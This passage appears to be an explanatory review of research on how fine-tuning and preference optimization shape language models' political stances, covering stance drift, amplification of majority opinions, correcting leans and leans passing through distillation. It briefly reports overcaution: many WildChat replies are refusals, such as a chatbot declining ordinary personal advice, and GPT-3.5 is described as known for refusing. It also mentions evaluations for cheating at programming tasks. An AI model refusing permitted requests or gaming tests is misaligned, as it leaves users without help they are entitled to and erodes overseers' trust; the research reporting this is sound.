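The change may have been even faster than the drift time of 0.09 implies. Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 500, so 0.09 corresponds roughly to the first copy they could test. By then the model had seen about 64,000 examples, far more than the 1,000 from which LIMA learned its style.

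The models' stances resembled those in their training data. Among the WildChat examples similar to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the similar Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Both count as neutral in the stance distribution, so a reply telling the man with the worrying friend that a chatbot can't give personal advice would be classified the same way as one that weighed honesty against support.

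One proposed explanation for Alpaca's lean towards support for immigration is that machine-written data tends to be agreeable. This can't be the full explanation, because a model that answered yes to every question would oppose immigration when asked whether to stop it.

Some of the early change may also come from the base model learning to answer questions at all. But the same base model moved towards neutrality on one dataset and towards support on the other, so learning the format can't explain the difference.

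The comparison is limited evidence about organic text because models wrote the replies in both datasets, although WildChat's prompts are organic and most of Alpaca's are machine-written. The model trained on WildChat was the more evasive one, probably because the replies in that dataset came from GPT-3.5, which was known for refusing. The datasets also differ in size and tasks. The experiment shows that the choice of SFT data matters, but it can't show the effect of paying for demonstrations, because no contractor wrote the replies in either dataset.

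### Pairs that take the same side

Next, the researchers preference-tuned these models on two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, which contains model replies scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They compared three methods: PPO, the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model.

During preference optimization, the models generally kept the stances they had learned in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The paper's conclusion that preference optimization caused little or no drift is slightly too strong, since SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by 0.18 and for action on climate change by 0.27. Most other changes were smaller than these.

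The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected replies usually took the same position. Bhatia and colleagues call the difference between their stances the value gap and measure it as a distance:

value gap = √[(difference in support)² + (difference in neutral)² + (difference in oppose)²]

If the preferred reply is 80% neutral and 20% supportive, and the rejected one is 90% neutral and 10% supportive, the gap is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If one reply fully supported immigration and the other fully opposed it, the gap would be √2, or about 1.41, the largest possible. Most pairs in both datasets had small gaps and differed more in length, tone or style than in stance.

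The DPO loss shows why this matters:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the probability from the model being trained, π_ref is again the probability from the reference copy, and β is again how strongly the model is tied to that copy. Training makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, so two equally tactful replies to the café question can teach the model about layout but not about tact. A company could replace its raters with people of the opposite politics and get nearly the same model, as long as the two replies in each comparison took the same political side.

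To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset with large gaps. They had a Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supportive reply was always the preferred one, and in the other the opposing reply was. For the smallest Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, the share of replies taking the preferred side changed as follows:

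| Topic and preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |

Preference tuning, at least with DPO, can change a model's stances greatly. The researchers argue that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours but only partly moves it toward one it doesn't. The immigration figures somewhat fit this claim, but on abortion DPO moved the model about equally far in either direction.

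It is also unclear how much of the contrast between methods comes from the methods themselves. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed published recommendations and varied other settings, but the higher rate could still explain part of DPO's larger effect. PPO also wasn't weak in every case, since it raised opposition to action on climate change by 0.42 in another of their models.

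### What the base model brings

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* provides further evidence that SFT matters more than later stages. Researchers trained base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with SFT alone, and the resulting models scored much like the released versions on tests of misbehaviour, unnecessary refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers credit the combination of SFT and the original training, and don't extend the finding to other companies' models. The finding also may not hold for political opinions, such as a position on immigration, which differ from behaviours like refusing to cheat.

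A base model may already lean the same way as its SFT data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of documents from the training data of several open models. In the main corpus for Olmo 3's base model, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1. In the model's SFT data the ratio was 6.3 to 1, although only 2.6% of that data was political, compared with 6.0% of the main corpus.

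They then compared data and models on eight policy issues, including migration and welfare. For each issue, the stance of a dataset was

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

Researchers measured the models' stances by having them agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. The correlation between model and data was already 0.91 for Olmo 3's base model, and rose only to 0.96 after SFT. The base model favoured the same side as the later versions on every issue, though often less consistently.

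This complicates the idea that SFT establishes a model's values, but it doesn't show that the original corpus does. The correlations were calculated from eight issues, and all the datasets leaned the same way on each. The corpora used to train three unrelated families of base models had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model's stances would therefore correlate well even with a corpus it wasn't trained on, which makes it hard to attribute them to any one dataset. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that changing the data might not change the model's stances proportionally.

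SFT and later training can also reverse a base model's lean on some political questions. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that turning base models into assistants had a small or moderate effect on their answers to most political questions but reversed their lean on several. For example, two Llama 3.1 models switched sides on a question about stay-at-home parenting.

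The choice of test matters too. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the effect didn't differ between politically rich and neutral data. Rewording the prompts also changed the scores. A researcher who fine-tuned a model on contractors' political opinions and saw its score change would therefore need to train a second copy on neutral text before attributing the change to those opinions.

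### Eleven mixtures of opinion

A more direct way to trace a stance to the data is to control how common each opinion is in the data. Liu and colleagues did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using the American survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, such as "very harmful" and "somewhat helpful". This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

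They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 wordings, and held back the rest. For each comparison, they then built 11 training sets that differed only in their answers. The share of answers from the first group, p, rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters went through five training paths. All began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to the same question and learns from how their rewards compare. In paths with more than one stage, the earlier stages used an even mixture, so only the last could introduce a lean.

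The agreement score shows which group a model sides with:

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. A score of 0.5 means that it sides with both equally often. The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its data:

Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p if p is above 0.5, and p − Agr(p) if p is below 0.5

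For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama 3.1 sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it sided with either party, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12. After SFT on data with 40% Democratic answers, it sided with Democrats on 26% of such questions, for an amplification score of 0.14.

The table gives the amplification in percentage points, averaged across the three models and three comparisons. "Covered" questions appeared in the training data in other wordings, and "new" questions did not appear at all.

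| Training path | Covered questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

On questions the data covered, the model favoured the majority view more strongly than the data did in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. On new questions, the models generally still favoured the majority view, but less strongly than the data did.

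Liu and colleagues suggest that the path with DPO before GRPO amplified least because DPO makes a model very confident. The model then often gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, so its answers get similar rewards and the model learns little from GRPO.

Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in five times as many general knowledge questions as opinion questions, and when they started from models already tuned as assistants. A developer can't count on a large, varied dataset to offset a bias in the small part that contains opinions.

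### What the amplification score leaves out

Some of the amplification comes from counting only the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model learned the 60% mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 on every question. Its most likely answer would be Democratic every time, and its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the full probabilities, amplification shrank, especially after SFT, but didn't disappear.

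The measure that matters depends on how people use the model. If 60% of the demonstrations recommend tact and a developer sets a chatbot to always give its most likely reply, everyone who asks about a friend's café may get that advice. If the chatbot instead picks replies at random according to their probabilities, more people will get the minority's advice.

The training data also exaggerated how much the groups differ. It represented each group by its most common answer, even though Democrats and Republicans had answered many questions similarly. A question on which 52% of one party and 48% of the other chose "harmful" could enter the data as a clear disagreement. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) found that a model trained only on the most common answer to each question was worse at predicting the spread of people's opinions than the paper's other models. A client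 who keeps only one ideal reply to each prompt also discards information about how opinions vary.

A more serious problem is that the models partly learned which numbers to choose. The survey options were numbered, often from one extreme to the other. When Liu and colleagues reversed the options but kept the numbers in place, models usually leaned in the opposite direction. A model that had learned Democratic opinions would have chosen the same opinions under their new numbers. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect considerably for most paths.

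Training models to reason before answering reduced amplification. GPT-5.4 wrote a short first-person argument for each assigned answer, and the models learned to produce an argument followed by a choice. They still learned the lean in the data, but their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture there. Because GPT-5.4 wrote the arguments to fit assigned answers, the result doesn't show whether people's actual reasons would have the same effect.

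### Undoing a lean

A developer who discovers a political lean in a model can train it again on a better mixture. Liu and colleagues tested when this works, using 11 versions of Llama 3.1 that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of SFT could bring every version back to an agreement score of 0.5, and needed only a roughly even mixture, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers.

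DPO was less effective. An even mixture left the models close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. When DPO and then GRPO followed the first stage, four of the 11 versions did not reach 0.5 with any mixture in the last stage. That sequence was the worst at removing an existing lean, and it had also amplified new leans the least.

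Even a successful correction may leave some of the earlier training in place. Some models learned one party's answers in SFT and then switched to the other party's in a second stage. When the researchers halved the second stage's changes to the weights, models that had switched from Republican to Democratic returned to the Republican answer on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. For models that had kept the same lean throughout, the figure was 1% or less. So two models can give the same answers but respond differently to later changes, depending on what an earlier dataset taught them.

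### Opinions passed on through other tasks

A lean can also spread from one model to another through training data that contains no opinion questions. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama models with opposite leans as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three sets: sentences with a missing word, academic exam questions, or school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained smaller student models from three families on the answers, a process called distillation.

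They measured the result as a preference gap:

preference gap = Agr(student of the first teacher) − Agr(student of the second teacher)

The gap was positive in every reported average, so students tended to lean the same way as their teachers, even when the teachers had only solved mathematics problems.

The effect was small, however. The teachers' scores differed by an average of 63 percentage points on covered questions, while the students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. Some of the students' difference might again come from option numbers. One pair of teachers differed by 65 percentage points in how often they chose option 1 for the missing word, and a student that copied this habit would carry it into a numbered survey. But that can't easily explain the transfer through exam questions, which had lettered options, or through written solutions to mathematics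 problems. The researchers don't identify what in those answers transmitted the preference.

If traits can spread this way, deleting every example that expresses an opinion won't necessarily remove the opinion from a model. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* describes a related difficulty with Gemini, where removing SFT examples that showed an undesirable trait often worked surprisingly poorly. The possibility of traits spreading this way also makes it harder to dismiss contractors' secret use of chatbots on technical tasks as harmless. A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's solution to an algebra problem could pass on some of the chatbot's political lean, though the students' small gaps suggest the effect would be faint.

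### From survey answers to contractors

Because of amplification, a modest lean among contractors could become a larger one in the model. If 60% of the contractors who answered questions like the café one advised tact, a model that behaved as Llama 3.1 did with party opinions would advise tact 72% of the time. The effect was stronger in the education experiment, where Llama 3.1 gave college graduates' answers 97% of the time after SFT on data in which 80% of the answers were theirs.

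A small pool can easily have such a lean by chance. If a company drew 40 contractors at random from a population in which half favoured tact and half favoured candour, the team would split 60 to 40 or more unevenly about 27% of the time. A screening test like OpenAI's could make a lean more likely.

This is an inference from multiple-choice survey answers, and nobody has tested it on demonstrations. Contractors write paragraphs rather than choosing numbers, and their guidelines may require a neutral reply whatever they think. Amplification also appeared only on questions that the training data covered. InstructGPT's contractors wrote so few demonstrations on moral questions that most of the dilemmas users later raised would have been new to the model. On new questions, a model might lean less strongly than its contractors did. The risk of amplification is greater when a client commissions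 many replies on one contested subject.

A brief search found no study that trains one model on replies from paid people and a matched model on replies from unpaid people, then compares the models' values, although one may exist. Researchers could run such a study by paying half of a group of similar writers, fine-tuning one copy of a base model on each half's replies, and comparing the copies with the measures that Bhatia and colleagues developed.

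Researchers comparing paid and unpaid writers would need to measure the stances in the writers' replies as well as in the models trained on them. When the share of Democratic answers in the training data rose from 40% to 60%, Llama 3.1's agreement score rose by 46 percentage points, more than twice as much. At that rate, a five-point difference between paid and unpaid writers would become a difference of about 12 points between the two models. Someone who tested only the models would overestimate how much payment had changed people's advice.
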